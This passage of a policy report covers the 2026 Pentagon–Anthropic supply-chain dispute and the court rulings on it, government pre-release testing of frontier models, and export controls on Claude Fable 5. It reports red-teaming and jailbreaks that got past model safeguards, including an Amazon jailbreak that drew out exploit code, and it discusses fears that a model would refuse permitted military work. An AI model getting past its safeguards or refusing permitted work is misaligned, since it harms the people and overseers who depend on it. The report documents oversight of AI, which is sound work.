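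Whether Anthropic was seeking a veto depends largely on whether the Pentagon could buy something similar elsewhere. Hegseth said it could, and Amodei had offered to help with the switch. A supplier that declines some work has much less power when its customer can use other suppliers than when its refusal can stop an operation.

### Could the DPA have forced a change?

Hegseth never carried out the DPA threat, so no court considered it. The threat concerned Title I of the Act, not the power to collect information under section 705. Title I lets the president require companies to accept contracts he considers necessary for national defence, and to perform them ahead of other work. The Pentagon routinely attaches priority ratings to its orders, and most suppliers fill them without objecting.

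If the Pentagon had placed a priority order for Claude Gov on the existing terms, Anthropic would probably have had to fill it. Using an order to remove the two limits would have been harder, because Commerce Department regulations let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", unless Commerce directs otherwise. Anthropic could have argued that the limits were such terms, since they had been in the military's usage policy from the start. The government could have replied that terms of sale cover matters such as price and delivery, not how the military uses the goods. If the government had won that argument, the Pentagon would have had the same model without the contractual limits, though Claude might still have refused some requests because of its training.

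To change that behaviour, officials would have had to make Anthropic retrain the model. The regulations also let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, and a Claude retrained to select targets is arguably a new product. The government's best precedent is Trump's use of Title I in March 2020 to make General Motors accept orders for ventilators, which it had never sold. But the company was already preparing to build them and did not contest the order. Anthropic could also have repeated Apple's 2016 argument that making engineers write software to the government's specification is compelled speech.

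The statute's history also favours a narrow reading. The original DPA gave the president a separate power to requisition property, which Congress allowed to lapse in 1953. A court mindful of *Youngstown* would probably hesitate to find a power over product design in a section about which orders a company fills first. The Pentagon would therefore have had a fair chance of obtaining the existing model, but a much weaker chance of making Anthropic build a different one.

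### Laws written for hostile suppliers

Hegseth based his formal findings on two statutes. Congress passed the first in 2010 because it feared that suppliers in a global market might put malicious code or counterfeit parts into military systems. In its 2012 instructions, the Pentagon described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The second statute is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which any executive agency can use.

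| | 2010 statute (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 statute (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Type of risk | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion of a national security system | Sabotage, malicious functions, theft of data or other manipulation of information technology |
| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and nothing less intrusive is reasonably available | The same |
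| Notice to the supplier beforehand | None in the statute | Notice and 30 days to respond, except in urgent cases |
| Notice to Congress | Yes | Yes |
| Where to challenge it | Federal trial court | Federal appeals court in Washington |

Both laws limit what the government can forbid contractors to do. Under the 2010 statute, a designated company cannot supply technology for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or military command, either directly or as a subcontractor. Contractors can still use its products in unrelated work. The 2018 statute covers a wider range of technology but still concerns government procurement. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* advises contractors that they need to remove Anthropic's products only if a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing. Neither law supports the ban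 on "any commercial activity" in Hegseth's post, and the government's lawyers later conceded that no statute did.

The best-known earlier exclusions involved foreign companies that officials suspected might be used by their governments. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to find and remove antivirus software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company. Such software can read almost every file on a computer, and officials feared that Russian law could require Kaspersky to help the country's intelligence services. The department let Kaspersky answer in writing before making its decision final. Congress then banned the products across the government, and in 2018 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the ban was a protective measure, not an unlawful punishment.

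The rule on Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, was closer to the ban in Hegseth's post. A 2018 law stops agencies from buying Huawei equipment and from contracting with companies that use it as an essential part of their own systems, even for private work. But Congress wrote that rule, and a federal judge in Texas upheld it in 2020, whereas Hegseth tried to impose a wider ban on an American company by social media post.

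### The ruling in California

On 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts. It challenged Trump's and Hegseth's posts and the use of the 2010 statute before Rita Lin, a trial judge in San Francisco. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explained that the 2018 statute required a separate petition to the appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the notice.

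Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memorandum Michael wrote on 2 March, the first working day after Hegseth's post. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also complained that the company had begun behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

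The technical claim was wrong, because once a Claude model is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot access it, change it or shut it down. A new version is a separate model, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving it. Michael repeated his warning in a sworn statement on 17 March but had dropped it by 24 March. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might hide something in a future model. Lin answered that the Pentagon controls when it installs a new model, and that any software supplier could try the same thing.

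She ruled against the government on several grounds:

- **Free speech.** The government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. Lin relied partly on *Vullo* in rejecting the argument that a dispute over business terms involves no speech.
- **Fair procedure.** The government had damaged the company's reputation and barred it from federal work without first telling it why or letting it respond.
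- **Definition.** The 2010 statute concerns covert sabotage by an adversary, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly.
- **Required steps.** Nothing in the record discussed less intrusive measures, although the law required Hegseth to explain to Congress why none would do. The Pentagon's regulations also called for a risk assessment by its intelligence under secretary, but Michael had written it while he was negotiating with Anthropic.
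- **Pretext.** Officials kept negotiating after they had called the company a threat. In April they discussed working with it on Mythos, a new model that Anthropic was offering for cyber defence.

On free speech, the government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the clause without speaking publicly. Hegseth's ultimatum supports this, because he tied the designation to the contract term. Lin pointed out that government lawyers had also claimed to fear secret changes to the model regardless of the contract's terms, so accepting the clause would not have removed the supposed danger. She also noted that Anthropic had kept the same limits for two years without the Pentagon raising any supply-chain concern. Her argument is strongest on the breadth of the measures, because a worry about military software does not explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude or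 why a contractor could not buy it for its own accounts department.

Anthropic lost one claim that matters for executive power more broadly. It argued under *Youngstown* that the president had no authority to tell every agency to stop using its products, but Lin held that the company had not shown that he clearly exceeded his constitutional powers. She also left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers and to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

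### The ruling in Washington

The appeals court in Washington had been less sympathetic from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 statute. The judges weighed the financial risk to one company against the danger of managing the military's AI purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

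On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion that the 2010 statute required a bad motive, but held that the 2018 statute did not. The 2018 definition covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", so the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had said that it trained restrictions into Claude. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" the company might design the model to refuse work that the department considered necessary and permitted under its contract.

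This reasoning avoids the error in Michael's memorandum, because a model can refuse an order even if no one at Anthropic intervenes. But the evidence that Claude Gov would do so was thin. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) identifies two incidents the court relied on. In one, Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at a federal agency. Lin's ruling describes such an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The other was Anthropic's alleged objection to a military operation. In the California case, neither side disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to the use in question. The majority asked only whether Hegseth's fear was reasonable, and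 it resolved doubts about the statute's meaning in the government's favour on national security grounds.

The department had not followed the 2018 statute's procedure for warning a supplier, but the majority considered the failure harmless because a response from Anthropic would not have changed Hegseth's mind. The majority also disagreed with Lin on free speech, finding that Anthropic was excluded for refusing a contract term, not for its advocacy. But the two courts were reviewing different measures. Katsas and Rao considered only an exclusion from Pentagon supply, while Lin also had to rule on the posts, which contained insults and much wider bans.

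Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that is open about its limits and enforces them honestly is not a supply-chain risk under the 2018 statute, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Her reading fits the rest of the definition better, since "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions. If the phrase covered any arranging or controlling of how a product works, it would apply to every software company.

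On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had still not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

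As long as both rulings stand, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and tell contractors not to use it in their work for the department. Other agencies can still buy Claude, and contractors can use it for other work. The California injunction blocks Trump's order to the agencies, Hegseth's wider ban and the designation under the 2010 statute.

### Pressure on safeguards

The Pentagon did not lack information about Claude. It tested each model before use with prompts that imitated real military tasks, and Anthropic's role was limited to answering the Pentagon's questions. A subpoena or a section 705 survey would have produced more documents but would not have changed the usage policy.

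A developer can usually comply with a demand for test results without changing its product or its promises to other customers. But Hegseth's demand required Anthropic to abandon limits it considered essential to its purpose, so the company was willing to risk billions of dollars to keep them. By excluding Anthropic, the Pentagon lost a model it had praised, and the two limits stayed in Anthropic's policy. The threat may have influenced other companies more, and Lin thought they were its intended audience. Trade associations told her that their members feared similar treatment.

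The two rulings also give developers different reasons to speak out or keep quiet. Anthropic won its free-speech claim in California because it had criticised the government publicly. A developer that refused a contract clause without criticising the government publicly would depend on the limits in the procurement statutes, which the Washington majority read loosely. On that reading, an agency could exclude a model for any refusal its developer had trained into it, if the agency reasonably thought the refusal endangered national security and no milder measure was available. That could include a safeguard against helping to make a pathogen, if it also blocked the agency's own research on defences.

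## Government testing before release, 2024 to 2026

While the Pentagon and Anthropic argued over contract terms, another part of the government was testing Anthropic's models with the company's consent. This testing began in 2024 as technical help for developers. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI was holding back a finished model at officials' request.

### The agreements of 2024 and 2026

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up in late 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institute announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The companies agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release, and to work with it on ways to measure and reduce risks.

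The institute and its British counterpart soon published two sets of results. In November 2024 they reported on an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers had used publicly known jailbreaks to get past its built-in safeguards in most cases. In December they reported that OpenAI's o1 had solved 45 per cent of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35 per cent for the best earlier model in the comparison. Both models were already on sale when the reports came out.

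In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI, dropping "safety" from its title, but continued the testing. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

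Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with some or all of its safeguards removed. When a model refuses to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), testers learn little about what it could do for someone who had jailbroken it or stolen its weights. The agreements also allow tests on classified systems, and experts from other agencies can take part.

CAISI can tell the developer what it has found and share the results within the government, but it cannot order a repair or delay a release. NIST describes one purpose of the agreements as "driving voluntary product improvements", and this sometimes works well. In 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent could have taken over a user's session about half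 the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The company plainly wanted them fixed, but the agreements offer no remedy when a developer and the testers disagree about whether a model is safe to release.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release it to the public. According to the company, Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It could also exploit the flaws it found. In a test on the Firefox browser, Mythos produced a working exploit 181 times, compared with twice in several hundred attempts for Anthropic's previous best model.

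Outside tests supported Anthropic's main claim about its model Mythos, though the company had a commercial interest in making it sound powerful. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, and that no earlier model had completed it.

Anthropic gave Mythos to selected companies and agencies through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic was therefore deciding which banks, utilities and government offices could protect themselves first, only a month after the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of large banks to discuss the danger. By early May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's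 heavy hand* (2026), and the White House was preparing to become a "gatekeeper" for the strongest models. It was also drafting guidance to let agencies use Anthropic's new models despite the designation.

Until then, the administration had treated safety testing mainly as a possible obstacle to competing with China. A reporter interviewed in PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* said Mythos "changed all of those conversations". Officials who disliked regulation could still want early access to Mythos, because the government could use it to find weaknesses in its own systems and possibly to attack those of other countries.

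### From 90 days to 30

Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May. He postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* reports that the unsigned draft asked developers to submit their models 90 days before release. Companies reportedly wanted 14 days, and the order Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30.

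The difference between a 90-day and a 14-day review matters commercially because developers replace their models so quickly. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 on the market by early May and was ready to launch its successor by early July. A 90-day review could have lasted for most of the time a model was the company's best product. A 14-day review, however, would give testers little time to build new tests for abilities they had not expected.

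### What Executive Order 14409 says

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. It was to work as follows:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. If so, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property protect what it hands over.
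3. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners that will get early access, with the aim of strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials, using a classified process that measures only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would fall outside the definition. A developer can't look up the threshold, so it has to ask whether its model is covered. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, whose criteria are public.

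In the order, the 30 days come before the release to partners, which may be weeks or months ahead of the public launch. News reports often described them as a period before public release. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company that offered the government two days would still comply with the order's text.

| | 2023 reporting order | CAISI agreements | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
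| Models | Above a published level of computing power | Those of companies that signed | Above a classified level of cyber capability |
| Main risks | Weapons, cyberattacks, evading human control | National security risks in general | Cyberattacks |
| What officials get | Written reports | The model, before and after release | The model, before partners get it |
| May the company refuse? | No | Yes | Yes |
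| Power to stop a release | None | None | None |

The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA share responsibility for the framework. The Treasury's role makes sense given the alarm over the banks. The Commerce Department is only consulted, through the director of NIST, and the order does not mention CAISI.

Section 3 ends with a reassurance for opponents of regulation that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only what officials can do under that section, and the order elsewhere preserves every power that agencies already have by law. The order did not stop the Commerce Department from using one of those powers, export control, against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within two weeks.

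### Limited launches in summer 2026

OpenAI had planned to make GPT-5.6 generally available on its launch day. Instead, it first released the model to a small group of partners whose participation it had "shared with the government". Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the change "bad news" and said the government had requested it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the go-ahead for a broad launch.

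This request went beyond the procedure in the order, which covers access before a model reaches trusted partners. OpenAI's partners already had GPT-5.6, and officials wanted the company to keep it from everyone else. The order sets no time limit for that stage and no test that a model must pass before wider release.

On 17 July CNBC reported that officials had also begun to choose the partners. Until then, Anthropic had selected the members of Project Glasswing itself, and OpenAI had done the same for a similar programme, Daybreak, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). Both lists now reportedly needed the government's approval. Quartz (2026) describes a new federal programme, Gold Eagle, whose approval a company would need before bringing partners into a launch.

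The headlines overstate the evidence for this. CNBC relied on unnamed sources, and other accounts of its story differ on whether officials already controlled the lists or were moving to do so. An administration official denied the broader claim, saying that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies", according to Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful*. That correctly describes the law on voluntary testing, but it is hard to reconcile with what had happened to GPT-5.6 a few weeks earlier, unless a decision counts as entirely the company's even when the company makes it unwillingly at the government's request.

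Control of an access list affects many businesses besides the developer. A bank on the list can find and fix its flaws months before a rival that is left off. A security firm on the list can sell a better service and may take customers from one that is not. The order already directed companies to "collaborate" with the government on selecting partners, but a veto would give officials much more power, because they could use it to reward or punish companies that have nothing to do with building AI.

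Foreign governments also had an interest. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argued that access to such models helps defenders worldwide and that regulators need to know what the models can do. It concluded that the United States was now regulating powerful AI in a way it had said it would not.

### The unpublished framework

The 60 days ran out on 1 August. A White House official said that the framework was complete but would not describe its contents or say who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order had called for a framework designed "with AI developers", but at the start of 4 August four of the largest, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had still not seen the details, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Staff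 briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others that day. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios for *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that only companies in the process would receive the details.

People familiar with the plans told the press they expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way. Politico's sources said it would cover only the top models from American developers and leave out cheaper ones. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that outsiders would not learn which companies were covered, what criteria applied or who the trusted partners were.

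CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review's findings or say whether a review took place. Altman had volunteered that OpenAI submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". His remark is among the little public evidence that anyone has used the framework, but it does not cover what the reviewers found or whether OpenAI changed anything.

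Smaller developers had a particular grievance because, without access to the rules, they could not tell whether their next model would be covered or plan a launch around a review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported critics' fear that the government was quietly deciding who would get a head start. In October, Conner added in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that outsiders did not know whether a company in the framework could still share its models with other governments. OpenAI and Anthropic have both let the British institute test models before release, so a restriction would deprive the public of an independent source of results.

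Reed Albergotti, a technology journalist, defended the secrecy in Semafor's *View: The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. He thought the framework's real use was to give the government a head start on new offensive and defensive abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. He also thought the public was not being denied a hidden safety standard, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe.

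There is good reason to classify the tests themselves. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well or badly on them, and a list of what the NSA tests for might help an attacker. But these risks are a poor reason to hide how long a review lasts, how a developer can dispute a result or how officials choose partners.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates over executive power, sued the White House cyber and science offices, the Treasury and BIS under FOIA to obtain the framework, which its *Complaint* (2026) called "the rules by which the federal government now governs" the release of advanced models. The two sides reached an agreement in September. But the cyber office later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

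### Licensing without a licence

Critics began calling the system a licensing regime before the framework existed. In mid-June, Insurance Journal (2026) wrote that the administration had moved to create the regime its order said it was not creating. The Center for American Progress made the same argument after the GPT-5.6 launch, and Conner used "de facto" licensing in his title.

A licence is legal permission to do something that would otherwise be an offence, but OpenAI would have broken no law by releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone on the first day. A true licensing system also gives applicants some protection. For example, a pesticide maker applying for registration can read the criteria and go to court if the agency refuses.

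The request's practical force depended on what OpenAI expected to happen if it refused. The Center for American Progress considers it "certain" that the company had noticed how the government treated Anthropic in June. Outsiders cannot be certain of OpenAI's motives, and it had other reasons to keep officials happy, including its Pentagon contract. But it is unlikely that the company delayed because it shared the officials' worries, since Altman called the limited launch bad news in his post and promised to reach general availability as fast as possible.

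No company is publicly known to have refused a request. Such a case would be the best test, because it would show whether refusing had consequences. Some companies may have refused without anyone noticing, since they need not disclose whether they take part. The evidence so far supports the limited conclusion that, by July, official consent had become something close to a condition of release for the strongest models of OpenAI and Anthropic. It does not show that Google or xAI faced the same condition, and smaller developers may have faced none.

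A court could examine whether a request that the government calls "voluntary" is voluntary in practice. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), the federal appeals court in Washington struck down guidance on monitoring air pollution because the Environmental Protection Agency was treating it as binding without having gone through the public rulemaking process. An AI developer could bring a similar claim, but the law behind that case applies to agencies and not to the president. The developer would have to show that a department such as the Treasury had made a final decision, which is difficult when the request comes by telephone and the rules are secret. It would also have to be willing to sue the officials who will review its next model. An organisation left off an access list has less to lose by suing, but it would first have to prove that the government, rather than the developer, had excluded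 it.

### CAISI's reduced role

Meanwhile, the civilian testers' position was weakening. Congress had provided up to $10 million to set up the original institute in 2024, whereas Britain started its own with £100 million. The US institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after Trump took office. In May 2026, MeriTalk still described Chris Fall as newly appointed to the job.

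After Trump signed the June order, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal described a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see.

CAISI could still test models and brief other officials during the pause, but the public could no longer check the claims of developers or officials against its findings. When the institute reported in 2024 that common jailbreaks got past Claude's safeguards, customers could compare that with Anthropic's own claims, and other researchers could criticise the method. If findings go only to officials, a developer can dismiss a weakness without public embarrassment, and officials can cite an alarming result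 that no one else can examine.

The NSA is probably better equipped than CAISI to judge a model's hacking ability, because it does such work itself. But it has an interest in exploiting software flaws, which could conflict with getting those flaws fixed. Because the June order covers only cyber capabilities, government tests of whether models can help people make biological weapons still depend on the older agreements with CAISI.

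### Should testing be mandatory?

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who backed Trump, has long opposed this kind of control. In a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, he argued that companies should be free to build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can". He also warned that established firms would use talk of danger to win government protection from start-ups. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of doing this. Their concern is reasonable, since a company with hundreds of safety staff can handle a 30-day review more easily than one with twenty employees. Exempting weaker models would address much of this concern, and the current framework reportedly does so.

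Some Republicans want far more than the order provides. In 2025 Senator Josh Hawley, a populist who distrusts large technology companies, and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed a compulsory testing programme at the Energy Department. Developers that released an advanced model without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day. Some in Trump's coalition therefore consider voluntary testing too lenient on the companies, while others consider it too burdensome.

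Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said he supported clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Siméon Campos, founder of an AI start-up, warned in the same article that developers might game any benchmark the rules relied on.

OpenAI's Sam Altman disliked the delay to GPT-5.6, but in September he told Axios that working closely with the American and British safety institutes would become more important as models improved. He was supporting testing, which developers can accept more easily than an official's right to act on the results.

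In June, before the clash over Fable and Mythos, Amodei called for mandatory tests and audits, and for a government power to block or reverse a release when outside assessors found unacceptable risks, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that the law should avoid "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power". On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: testing and auditing, risk assessments, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and a slower pace of development. He wants "rigorous, mandatory testing by government agencies and/or third-party organizations they license", as quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

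Anthropic already pays for much of this work, so a legal duty would cost it less than it would cost some rivals, as Sacks would point out. But Amodei was asking for a power that officials could use against his own company, five months after they stopped two of its models by other means. A statute could at least require officials to give reasons. Axios noted in June that the government had shown it could stop a model from spreading but had not settled who should make that decision or on what evidence.

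Whether a statute would help depends partly on how much one trusts the officials who would apply it. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the administration has used regulatory power to play companies off against one another and has retaliated against AI developers. Some readers see this as a reason to deny officials a formal power to block models, but officials delayed GPT-5.6 without one. Under a statute, OpenAI could have asked a judge to review that decision.

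The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks the risks are greater than Amodei does, objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that careful work can make the dangers very small. Testing before release relies on a similar assumption, that testers will recognize a dangerous model and that it will do no harm before they examine it. The Hugging Face break-in involved an unreleased model, so a review timed to the launch could have come too late. One proposal that Axios quoted in June would have assessors examine the most capable models inside each company at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter, whether or not the company plans to release them.

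## The June 2026 export directive on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed the order on voluntary testing, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreigner use its two newest models. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. National Law Review (2026) called the licence requirement the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. The department lifted the controls after 18 days, apparently before any court had ruled on whether the law allowed them.

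### Three days on the market

Anthropic released the models on Tuesday 9 June. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5 went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards. These include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set Fable's classifiers to block many harmless requests too, as *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. A user who got slightly past them would usually still reach only harmless material.

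Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations helped Anthropic attack these safeguards for thousands of hours. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none of them found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities at once. The company said it had warned at the launch that no developer could make a model immune to narrower jailbreaks.

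Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, soon found a jailbreak and told Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about another subject, and that they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that officials called Anthropic at about 1 p.m. the next day and set a 90-minute deadline. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. By about 10 p.m. nobody could use either model, though Anthropic's older models stayed available.

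### Why a rule about foreigners became a recall

Lutnick's letter required a licence before Anthropic sent either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. Export rules define a foreign person as anyone who is not an American citizen or lawful permanent resident, with a few exceptions, and the term includes companies incorporated abroad. An engineer on a work visa at Anthropic's offices could no longer use the models she was working on. The requirement had no end date, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaking it.

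Under the letter, Anthropic could still serve Americans in the United States, but an online service rarely knows its users' citizenship. It may have an e-mail address, a payment card and the rough location of the connection, none of which distinguishes a Canadian in Seattle from an American there. Business customers made the problem harder because many had built Claude into their own software, and Anthropic would have had to rely on them to screen their employees, contractors and customers.

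The order took effect at once, and Anthropic, which had only hours to comply, chose to withdraw the product. With a few months' notice, it might have checked identity documents instead, as banks do. Mistakes could also be expensive. A wilful violation of export law can bring 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. PolicyRisk, a reference site, puts the usual civil maximum at about $377,700 per violation, so a thousand forbidden conversations could in theory cost $378 million.

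The ban on foreign staff was also counterproductive. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a control could keep the models from some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

### The talks and the three letters

On Saturday 13 June, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, published the administration's account. He said officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and had acted "reluctantly" after he refused. They wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic patched the flaw, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. The next day, security professionals sent Lutnick an open letter asking him to remove the controls and commit to a new process for assessing AI risks. The letter had more than 120 signatures, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts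 Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June, after several virtual meetings. Lutnick was travelling to the G7 summit in France with Trump, so his department's teams led the discussions. The national cyber director, the White House science office, the NSA and the Treasury's chief information officer also took part. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) described scores of meetings, made harder by personality clashes and poor communication.

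Two Republicans and two Democrats in Congress sent Lutnick 12 questions on 18 June about his evidence, legal authority and criteria for restoring access, and asked for answers by 26 June. Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on 26 June and removed them on 30 June.

| Letter | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence for every foreign user, Anthropic's staff included | The same |
| 26 June | No change | No licence for approved organisations, their foreign employees or Anthropic's foreign staff |
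| 30 June | No licence | No licence |

According to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026), the second letter covered more than a hundred companies and some government agencies. It let Mythos, the model with fewer safeguards, return first. That order makes sense if officials worried mainly about who was using the models, since they had approved every organisation on the list, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

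Anthropic began restoring Fable to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos remained limited to approved organisations while the company discussed wider access with the government, although the model no longer needed an export licence.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

Amazon's researchers had used the jailbreak to get Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Sacks described this as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". He was concerned that Fable contains the same model as Mythos, so anyone who got past its safeguards might reach hacking abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous for the public. Baran (2026) reported in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that NSA reviewers had also raised concerns.

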